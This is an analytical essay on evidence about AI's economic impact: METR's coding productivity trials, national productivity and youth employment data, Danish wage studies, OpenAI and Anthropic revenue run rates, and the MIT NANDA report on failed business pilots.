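| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
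| Measured | 119 |

METR thought the gap between developers' estimates and the measured effect (the last two rows) was better established than the slowdown, and considered making it the headline (METR, 2025). The low end of the slowdown's confidence interval is only 2%, but even if that were the true effect, developers who thought AI had saved them 20% would have been off by 22 percentage points.

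### Why it felt faster

The design makes a slowdown rather odd, since developers could always ignore the AI and presumably would if they noticed it was wasting their time.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found some support for five: this overconfidence, the developers' strong familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it.

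The researchers found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. For instance, developers who used similar editors with and without AI still had a 24% slowdown, so an unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause.

Lack of practice was harder to judge. The only developer who initially reported over 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which encouraged the idea that the others just needed to learn the tool. A second developer later corrected their reported experience to over 50 hours, and adding their tasks reduced the group's speedup to about zero.

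Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and did 19 tasks for the trial over about a month of weekends. The AI's code didn't match the style of neighbouring files, and the AI got stuck on formatting errors and had to be restarted when its work went badly wrong. Gemini produced long justifications for adding a constant that the web standard doesn't contain. Denicola forecast that one performance task with AI would take half an hour, but it took over four hours. Without AI, he worked directly on the code, in a project he knew well, and the screen recorder discouraged distractions.

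Denicola enjoyed turning repetitive work into a game of getting the agent to do everything, but said, "I don't think it was faster." He also doubted that inexperience explained much, because the agent wasn't hard to learn. His forecasts were wrong in both directions, with and without AI, so, as he says, his individual tasks don't prove much. But his account suggests how someone could lose time and still prefer working this way. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

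### Trials that found gains

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI helped. Sida Peng and colleagues reported in 2023 that programmers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that this task suits AI unusually well, because the programmers started from nothing, could see the tests their code had to pass, and were writing something that probably resembled much of the model's training data. Elise Paradis and colleagues found a smaller gain of 21% on another assigned task.

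The largest trial, by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers doing their normal work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to GitHub's Copilot assistant completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their code showed little or no speedup, which is much closer to METR's result than the overall 26% increase is.

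These company trials counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before adding them to a project. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Pull requests are easy to count but a doubtful measure of work, because a developer who splits one change into two doubles the count without doing more work. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before deciding which ones developers could use AI for.

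The type of task and the developers' familiarity with the code seem to matter more than the tool. METR's developers had better models than most of the programmers in the earlier trials, so they should have gained more if the tool were the main factor, but they did worse.

Results also depend on whether researchers measure productivity or ask people about it. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 markers of productivity in the research on coding assistants, with a typical study using about five. Findings based on opinions were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested ones included many more neutral and negative results. This is consistent with the gap METR found between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually did. But the two kinds of study often measure different things, and someone can be right that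 AI makes their job more pleasant even if it doesn't make them faster.

### The trial and the time horizons

Fortune presented the slowdown as a challenge to the "dominant narrative" that AI makes work more efficient. People with long timelines took it as evidence that benchmark gains weren't reaching real work. Leading models could already solve around half the problems on SWE-bench Verified, yet people fixing bugs in real projects were slower with AI.

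People with short timelines could reply that the trial tested old tools in about the least favourable setting for them. The developers were experts working on their own very large projects, with strict standards and years of unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues call the result some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest, but also say it is consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

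The trial was harder for METR to explain, because its own chart gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the trial's tasks were about that long. Part of the explanation is that the chart and the trial measure different things. Time horizons compare people working without AI to AI working without people, according to notes on a talk at the AI Engineer conference, so they don't directly measure how well people and AI work together.

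In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 of the trial's tasks alone, which had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The model passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, close to the 41% that Toby Ord's half-life formula gives for tasks of that length if the model has a one-hour horizon. But when METR's staff read 15 of its solutions, they found none ready to merge. All four that had passed the projects' tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and most of the four had documentation or formatting problems.

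So the chart was roughly right about whether the code would work, but working code was only part of the job. But that doesn't fully explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one of the AI's solutions, compared with 78 minutes to do the whole task by hand. A developer who started from the AI's version should have saved time, unless prompting, waiting, reading the code and failed attempts took longer than the 36-minute difference. The estimates are also very rough, and they didn't come from the projects' maintainers.

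Familiarity with the code helps to explain the rest, because METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take newcomers, not maintainers. But if tasks that take a maintainer 1.3 hours would take a newcomer six or more, the model should probably have passed fewer than 38% of them. With only 18 tasks, it is hard to say how much this weakens the explanation.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study of how often AI-written code that passes tests is also usable. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems, along with human solutions that the projects had once accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They rejected about a third of the human solutions. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR thought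 this made the slowdown "slightly less surprising".

Having half the solutions rejected is still much better than having all of them rejected. The solutions came from both newer and older models, and the problems were much smaller. The models also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. Whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions is closing matters more for timelines. The share of solutions that maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

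### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted over 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

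Both new intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers overlaps slightly with the original. METR still thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. It called its data "very weak evidence" for how much more, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to 40 minutes each.

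1. With AI, the ten tasks take 760 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 24%.
2. The developer doesn't want to risk doing the AI-friendly tasks by hand, so submits only one of those four to the trial.
3. The seven submitted tasks take 640 minutes with AI and 700 without, a saving of 9%.
4. A colleague with the same amount of work, for whom AI saves 50%, refuses to join. The true average saving for the two is 37%, but the trial still finds 9%.

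Random assignment can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit.

In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks from the study. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

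The results were easy to quote selectively. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, since METR itself considered the data unreliable. Bowley found it more interesting that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review, made the opposite mistake by reporting that the follow-up left the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

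People with short timelines took the refusals as evidence that the tools had become too useful to give up. A sceptic can fairly object that developers had also felt faster in the first trial, when they were slower, since withholding tasks hides a benefit only if developers are right about where AI helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have refused for that reason.

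On balance, METR seems right that the follow-up underestimates the benefit. People can easily misjudge a 20% difference, but they are much less likely to mistake two hours for 20. The developers in the first trial also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. They said it was less useful on familiar work, and the measurements moderately supported this. Becker and colleagues had raised the selection problem before the follow-up found a small effect, warning in 2025 that heavy AI users might avoid such trials. One of their developers had also said they probably wouldn't take part again. The same bias may therefore have made the original slowdown look worse than it was.

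That doesn't show how large the true speedup is. METR found that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may be those who benefit most from AI. Neither trial tested models close to those available by late 2026.

### Faster at what?

The trials asked developers to do one task at a time, so they may miss the benefit of running many agents in parallel, which Denicola expected to be larger. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A model estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings per person ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the person with the highest figure usually had more than two agents running.

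METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit, because people choose AI for the tasks it does well and still have other things to do. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

People also start doing different work. In May, METR (2026) gave the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. There are three ways to measure the gain:

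- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 33% more productive.
- The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies somewhere between these, and depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it is 41%.

The three measures differ more as AI gets faster at particular tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67%, 200% and 124%. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it faster. For such a task, someone can truthfully say that AI did a week's work in an afternoon, even though nobody would have spent a week on it without AI.

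METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. In one version, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

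The sample wasn't representative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust the feeling of being faster, or overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated the value.

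Developers in the first trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that factor as a rough correction to the survey's threefold speedup would reduce it to about twofold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same since early 2025, and measuring it again would require people to do some of their work without AI.

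## Productivity, employment and growth figures

If AI makes individual workers faster, a country's output per hour worked should eventually rise faster too. American nonfarm businesses' output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau estimated in early 2026 that growth had averaged 2.2% a year over the business cycle that began in late 2019. Hourly output was therefore growing at about its usual rate nearly four years after ChatGPT's release.

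Productivity growth figures depend on the period chosen. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate, which assumes the quarter's pace continues for a whole year. The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%. The annualised rate for the previous quarter was 1.4%. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, lists growth of 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. The highest of these came in 2024, before reasoning models were in wide use.

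Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs site, reported that businesses had produced more for several quarters with roughly the same amount of labour. It thought the change might be lasting, and listed early AI adoption, other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff as possible causes. Output per hour can't separate these causes, and it also changes when statisticians revise their data. In early 2026 the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for six past quarters, which raised measured productivity although actual output had not increased.

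### From hours saved to growth

How large an effect to expect depends on how much people use AI and how much time it saves them. If AI assists a share *a* of work hours and saves a share *t* of the time on them, the share of labour saved is

S = a × t

If workers use AI for 6% of their hours and it saves a quarter of that time, the saving is 1.5% of all labour. The 6% is realistic, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI at 5.7% at the end of 2025. The quarter is an assumption, and METR's trials showed that time savings are hard to measure even for programmers.

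If people spend the saved time on equally valuable work, output per hour rises by 1/(1 − S) − 1:

| Hours assisted by AI | Time saved on them | Labour saved | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 25% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 590% |

These are total gains since people began using AI, not gains per year. Spread over 2023 to 2025, the 1.5% in the top row adds half a percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to miss when growth can change by a whole point from year to year. Todd forecast that AI would assist 12% of tasks by 2027. If AI still saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, a rise from 5.7% to 12% over two years would add about 0.8 points to annual growth, which might be just large enough to notice.

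AI may save little labour across an economy either because it is mediocre or because it is very good but rarely used. If AI saves 75% of the time on any task, but cautious employers use it for only 2% of hours, it saves 1.5% of the economy's labour. An AI that saves just 10% of the time but is used for 15% of hours saves the same amount, so the two economies' productivity statistics look the same. If AI use then reaches 50% of hours in both, the first economy saves 37.5% of its labour and the second saves 5%.

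The flat American figures are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do, and they surprised hardly anyone. Todd thought in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the same for different reasons, so the absence of a boom so far is little reason to switch camps.

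### Fewer openings for young workers

An effect on one group of workers could appear long before it changed the national totals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such an effect in records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The study followed a fixed set of firms, together employing 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks were to language models.

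Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if employment there had grown as fast as in the other occupations. That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the exposed ones.

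The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

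They don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, adjusting for education shrinks the gap, and it is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the timing rules AI out as the original cause, because vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They argue that employment then fell as people left and firms didn't replace them.

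This explains the start of the decline better than its continuation. People who were 25 or younger in June 2026 were at most 21 in spring 2022, so most of them hadn't started their careers when the hiring freeze began. For the gap to keep widening, something must have kept hiring in exposed jobs weak for four years, and AI is one plausible cause.

French data also point to hiring. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were down 28% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. But their departures from permanent jobs had also fallen, by 23% and 6% respectively.

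An occupation that used to have 100 hires and 100 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 77 departures, so it would shrink by only five people a year. People already working in it would barely notice, but those looking for their first job would find more than a quarter of the openings gone. The claims that AI is closing off careers to the young and that it has hardly affected employment could both be true of that occupation.

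The Canadian evidence is less clear. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Statistics Canada, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* adds that growth was weaker among people under 30 and among people without a bachelor's degree. The weaker growth among people without a degree is hard to attribute to AI, which is supposed to be best at replacing knowledge acquired at university. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations were having more trouble finding work, with no matching rise in layoffs. However, its comparison starts in 2019, so it also includes the pandemic.

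### The pay of Danish chatbot users

Exposure measures show where AI could be used, not where people use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The study estimated chatbots' effect on pay by comparing how much users' pay had changed since before chatbots with how much similar non-users' pay had changed.

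Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots' average effect on pay and hours was almost exactly zero, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large benefits.

Yet many of these people said they were saving time. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. With an eight-hour day, that group's savings alone would amount to at least 2.4% of all working time at those workplaces. If employers passed half of that gain on as pay, average earnings would rise by 1.2%, which is too little for the study to rule out. The lack of an effect among the heaviest users is harder to explain, unless they overestimated the time they saved or their employers kept the benefit.

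Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether firms were producing more, because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and some had new tasks that AI had created, such as checking its output. A firm could therefore have been producing more without changing anyone's pay. The March 2026 version of the study, which replaced one called "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", still uses pay records that stop in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, so it provides good evidence about early chatbots but almost none about agents.

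The Danish data also provide the best evidence against blaming AI for the lack of entry-level jobs. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark as well, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. Bergeaud and colleagues similarly found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such comparisons have problems, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and some may stop hiring because they expect it to do the work later. That could explain some of the Danish result, but hiring cuts based on a forecast aren't evidence that AI can already do the job.

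### Why the effect might still be small

The diffusion view's comparison with electric motors suggests one reason productivity gains from AI may be delayed. Many early factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor but kept the old shafts and belts, which limited where machines could stand until each machine had its own motor. Productivity gains from computers were also delayed, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

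Economists call one version of this a productivity J-curve. Firms first spend time on training and reorganisation, which statisticians mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Humlum and Vestergaard think their results look like the bottom of such a curve.

*AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. It found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly as an experiment or to a limited extent. Among firms that used AI, 74% used it mainly for support work such as sales and administration, and only 14% mainly in production. This fits the comparison with early electrification fairly well, when factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor without redesigning the factory. The comparison is weaker for the future, because a good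 enough AI could help a firm reorganise, which a motor could not do.

Others think the models themselves are missing something. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. One likely reason is that they lack continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job while doing it. A new employee who starts at half of an experienced colleague's output and gains ten percentage points a month catches up in the sixth month. A model that starts at 70% and stays there does better than the new employee for the first two months and worse from the fourth. It would still do well in a demonstration and on most benchmarks, which don't measure performance after months in a job.

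If Patel is right, employers who are slow to hand whole jobs to AI are responding to the fact that it is worse at them, not being cautious or old-fashioned. This matters for timelines because a single research advance could remove that obstacle, whereas on the diffusion view the obstacle is the need to reorganize every firm, which no single advance would do.

People with short timelines can accept the small effect and still expect a very large one soon. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time. Automating one of them lets a worker produce 11% more. Automating nine lets the same worker produce ten times the original output, and automating all ten means the job no longer needs a worker. Automating the ninth task therefore adds far more output than automating the first, although the AI has improved by the same amount. Economic data would change little during most of that progress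 and then change quickly.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AI does its share almost for free, that someone wants ten times the output, and that nobody has to check the nine automated tasks. It also gives no date. Employers would still have to adopt a system that can do all ten tasks, so the diffusion view could be correct about the economy even after such a system exists.

### What each explanation rules out

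| Explanation | Expected at firms that use AI heavily | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Gains that grow as the firm reorganises | A large rise in output per hour across the economy within a few years |
| No learning on the job | Small gains, even after years of use | Large gains across many kinds of work from models that still don't learn on the job |
| A late surge | Modest gains until AI can do whole jobs | AI that does whole jobs cheaply but brings little gain to firms that use it |

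The late-surge view is the hardest to refute with economic data because it predicts disappointing figures until the surge begins. To make it testable, its supporters have to name a date or a threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in 2025, predicting that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. If neither has happened by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong about the economy, regardless of how capable the models are by then.

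The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similarly clear prediction in the other direction, that AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over ten years, or less than about 0.7% in total. If AI saves a quarter of the time on 6% of work, it saves 1.5% of labour. If the saved time is put to good use, total factor productivity would rise by less than 1.5%, because it also takes account of capital, but probably by more than 0.7%. Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade would then already be too low.

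The most useful indicator would be the output gained per hour of AI-assisted work at firms that already use AI heavily. If this gain stays small as adoption rises, the models probably lack some necessary capability. If the gain is large but few firms use AI heavily, low adoption is limiting economic growth.

So far, use has spread much faster than gains. Only 31% of the French firms using generative AI reported that it had made them more productive. But this figure gives a firm trying out a chatbot the same weight as one that has rebuilt its operations, and firms that use AI more seem to gain more. In professional, scientific and technical services, where 84% of firms use generative AI, the net share reporting gains was 42.5%. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, observed that employment in computer programming fell over two years in both France and the United States while the value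 the industry produced rose. That is what a real productivity gain would look like, and it has appeared in the field where models are strongest. This is some evidence that limited adoption is holding back gains in programming, but it doesn't show that a hotel or a hospital would benefit as much from using AI as heavily.

Small gains at heavy users would still be consistent with either a J-curve or a lack of continual learning. Economists could test the two explanations by comparing firms that use the same model but adopted AI at different times. If gains depend on reorganisation, firms with four years' experience should be well ahead of firms with one. Experience should help little if gains depend on the model's abilities, and productivity should jump at old and new users alike when a better model comes out. The comparison would have to account for the tendency of well-run firms to adopt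 new technology first. In the French survey, 60% of the firms using AI or planning to use it expected it to raise their productivity within three years, so by 2029 there should be enough experienced users to make the comparison.

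## AI company revenue and failed business pilots

Most of the firms in the French survey were still waiting for productivity gains, but spending on AI models was growing about as fast as spending in any industry of that size ever has. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion. Less than a year earlier, a report that 95% of business AI projects had failed helped push down technology shares. People with short timelines tend to cite the revenue figure, while those with long timelines cite the failure rate.

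### A month times twelve

Most published revenue figures for AI companies are annualised revenue, or run rates, usually calculated by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. If a company sells $1 billion in March and $1.5 billion in April, its run rate rises from $12 billion to $18 billion, although its monthly sales rose by only $0.5 billion. If a one-off order caused the rise, it adds only that $0.5 billion to the year's revenue, not $6 billion.

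Companies can also start from a quarter or even a single day, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. OpenAI declined to tell her which method it uses. OpenAI adds a projection of customers' future usage to its subscription income, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

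Annualised growth rates swing even more because monthly growth compounds. Wiblin calculated in July that Anthropic had been growing at 8,400% a year, or about 45% a month. At 20% a month, the annual figure would have been under 800%. He also calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if the trend continued. That result is implausible, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the trend.

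| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Summer 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | – |
| Start of 2026 | – | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| Summer 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | almost $50 billion (September) | $68 billion (quarter × 4) | – |
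| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | – | – |

The run rates up to summer 2026 come from Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* and from Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). They are based on scattered press reports, so they don't add up exactly.

Anthropic's $68 billion run rate is firmer, because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. Sales for the first nine months of 2026 were roughly $33 billion, about half the run rate. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, which is a drop from 35-fold to under fivefold when annualised. Sales were still twelve times higher than a year before.

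The press reported two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue in September, $70 billion and $50 billion, based on different accounting methods. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while OpenAI, for certain partners, would record only $80 of revenue. Both methods follow American accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. Profit is the same under either method, but OpenAI's revenue was far below Anthropic's by OpenAI's own method and slightly above it by Anthropic's.

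### A flat autumn and large losses

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. Forlini, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the company's internal expectations. GPT-6.2 had not been popular with customers, and rivals were competing hard for them. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

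Two flat months are weak evidence of a slowdown. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might have started to slow, as it had dropped from tenfold a year to sevenfold. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in three months. Wiblin made the opposite mistake in July, when he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to pass a combined $200 billion by the end of the year. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need over $150 billion, more than twice its third-quarter rate.

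OpenAI also had large losses. Landymore puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, and the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A company can lose this much even if its customers pay more than it costs to serve them. At Anthropic, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, by Wiblin's figures. At 70%, a company keeps $70 of every $100 of revenue. If it then spends $120 on research and on training the next model, it loses $50.

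Sceptics can fairly reply that if customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, a company has to keep training just to hold on to its sales, so the $120 is a normal running cost. OpenAI's experience in the autumn partly supports this argument.

Anthropic has come closer to covering all its costs. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, after $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% over the summer, mostly because it had to rent computing power at short notice.

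### Where the 95% came from

The claim about failed projects comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The report states in its summary that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment. It draws on interviews, a review of 300 publicly known AI projects, and surveys, one of which covered executives and staff at 52 organisations. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, describes the sample differently, as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

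The 5% success figure appears in a comparison between "task-specific" tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job such as analysing contracts, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

| Share of organisations | Task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 60% | over 80% (including pilots) |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | – |
| Put them into use | 5% | nearly 40% |
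| Pilots that led to use | 25% | about 83% |

Only a fifth of the organisations piloted a task-specific tool, so if 5% of all the organisations succeeded, the success rate among pilots was 25%, a figure the headline left out. The other 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never considered such a tool, and it seems odd to count them as failed pilots.

The MIT NANDA study also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might not count, and neither would one whose benefits nobody had measured. One head of procurement told the researchers he couldn't see how to put a figure on helping his team work faster. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the study several times without finding any other support for the 95% failure figure. In a post that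 Futuriom quotes in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), he pointed out that "unsuccessful" on this definition does not mean zero returns.

Counting unfinished pilots as failures also makes the failure rate look worse. MIT NANDA found that large companies took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full use. Suppose a company starts one pilot a month for a year and each succeeds after nine months. At the end of the year, only three of the twelve are in use, and a survey that counted the other nine as failures would report a failure rate of 75%.

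The sample is also small. If the 5% comes from the 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them. Even if the sample were random, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. MIT NANDA called the figures "directionally accurate" and warned that they came from interviews, not company accounts.

The researchers' own conclusion was narrower than the headline and more interesting. They blamed neither regulation nor the intelligence of the models, but the fact that most tools didn't remember feedback or adapt to the work. A corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool preferred ChatGPT for first drafts. She still wouldn't trust it with important contracts, because it repeated the same mistakes and forgot what her clients liked. That is close to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint about continual learning. It gives less help to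 the diffusion view, since the researchers listed the idea that big companies are slow to adopt new technology among their "myths". About 90% of those companies had seriously considered buying an AI system. (Staff did rate resistance to new tools as the most common obstacle, so perhaps the companies were eager and the people in them weren't.)

News coverage left out most of this. *Fortune* headlined Estrada's 18 August article with the claim that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that investors, who were also nervous about some remarks by Sam Altman, had taken the research as an indictment of AI as a whole and sold their shares.

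### How sales can soar while pilots fail

Suppose 100 companies each spend $100,000 on a pilot. Ninety-five get nothing from it and stop. The other five are so pleased that they spend $10 million each the following year. The AI company's sales rise from $10 million to $50 million, even though 95% of the pilots failed.

Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that 250 customers pay Anthropic at least $10 million a year. The five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $1.7 billion each on average. Half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, but those payments make up under 0.1% of the companies' spending. For an optimist, this means there is enormous room to grow, while a pessimist could say that most big companies still spend very little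 on the market leader after four years of chatbots.

The two claims also concern different products. Much of the revenue comes from general models and coding agents, while the pilots that failed most often were task-specific tools. MIT NANDA found that staff at over 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, although only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A worker who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT adds to OpenAI's revenue even if the employer's project has stalled.

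The revenue figures and the pilot survey also cover different periods. When the report came out, the two companies had a combined run rate of about $18 billion. A year later, more than 80% of their run rate came from growth since the report, much of it after Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents popular. A survey from mid-2025 can't show whether those later customers were getting their money's worth.

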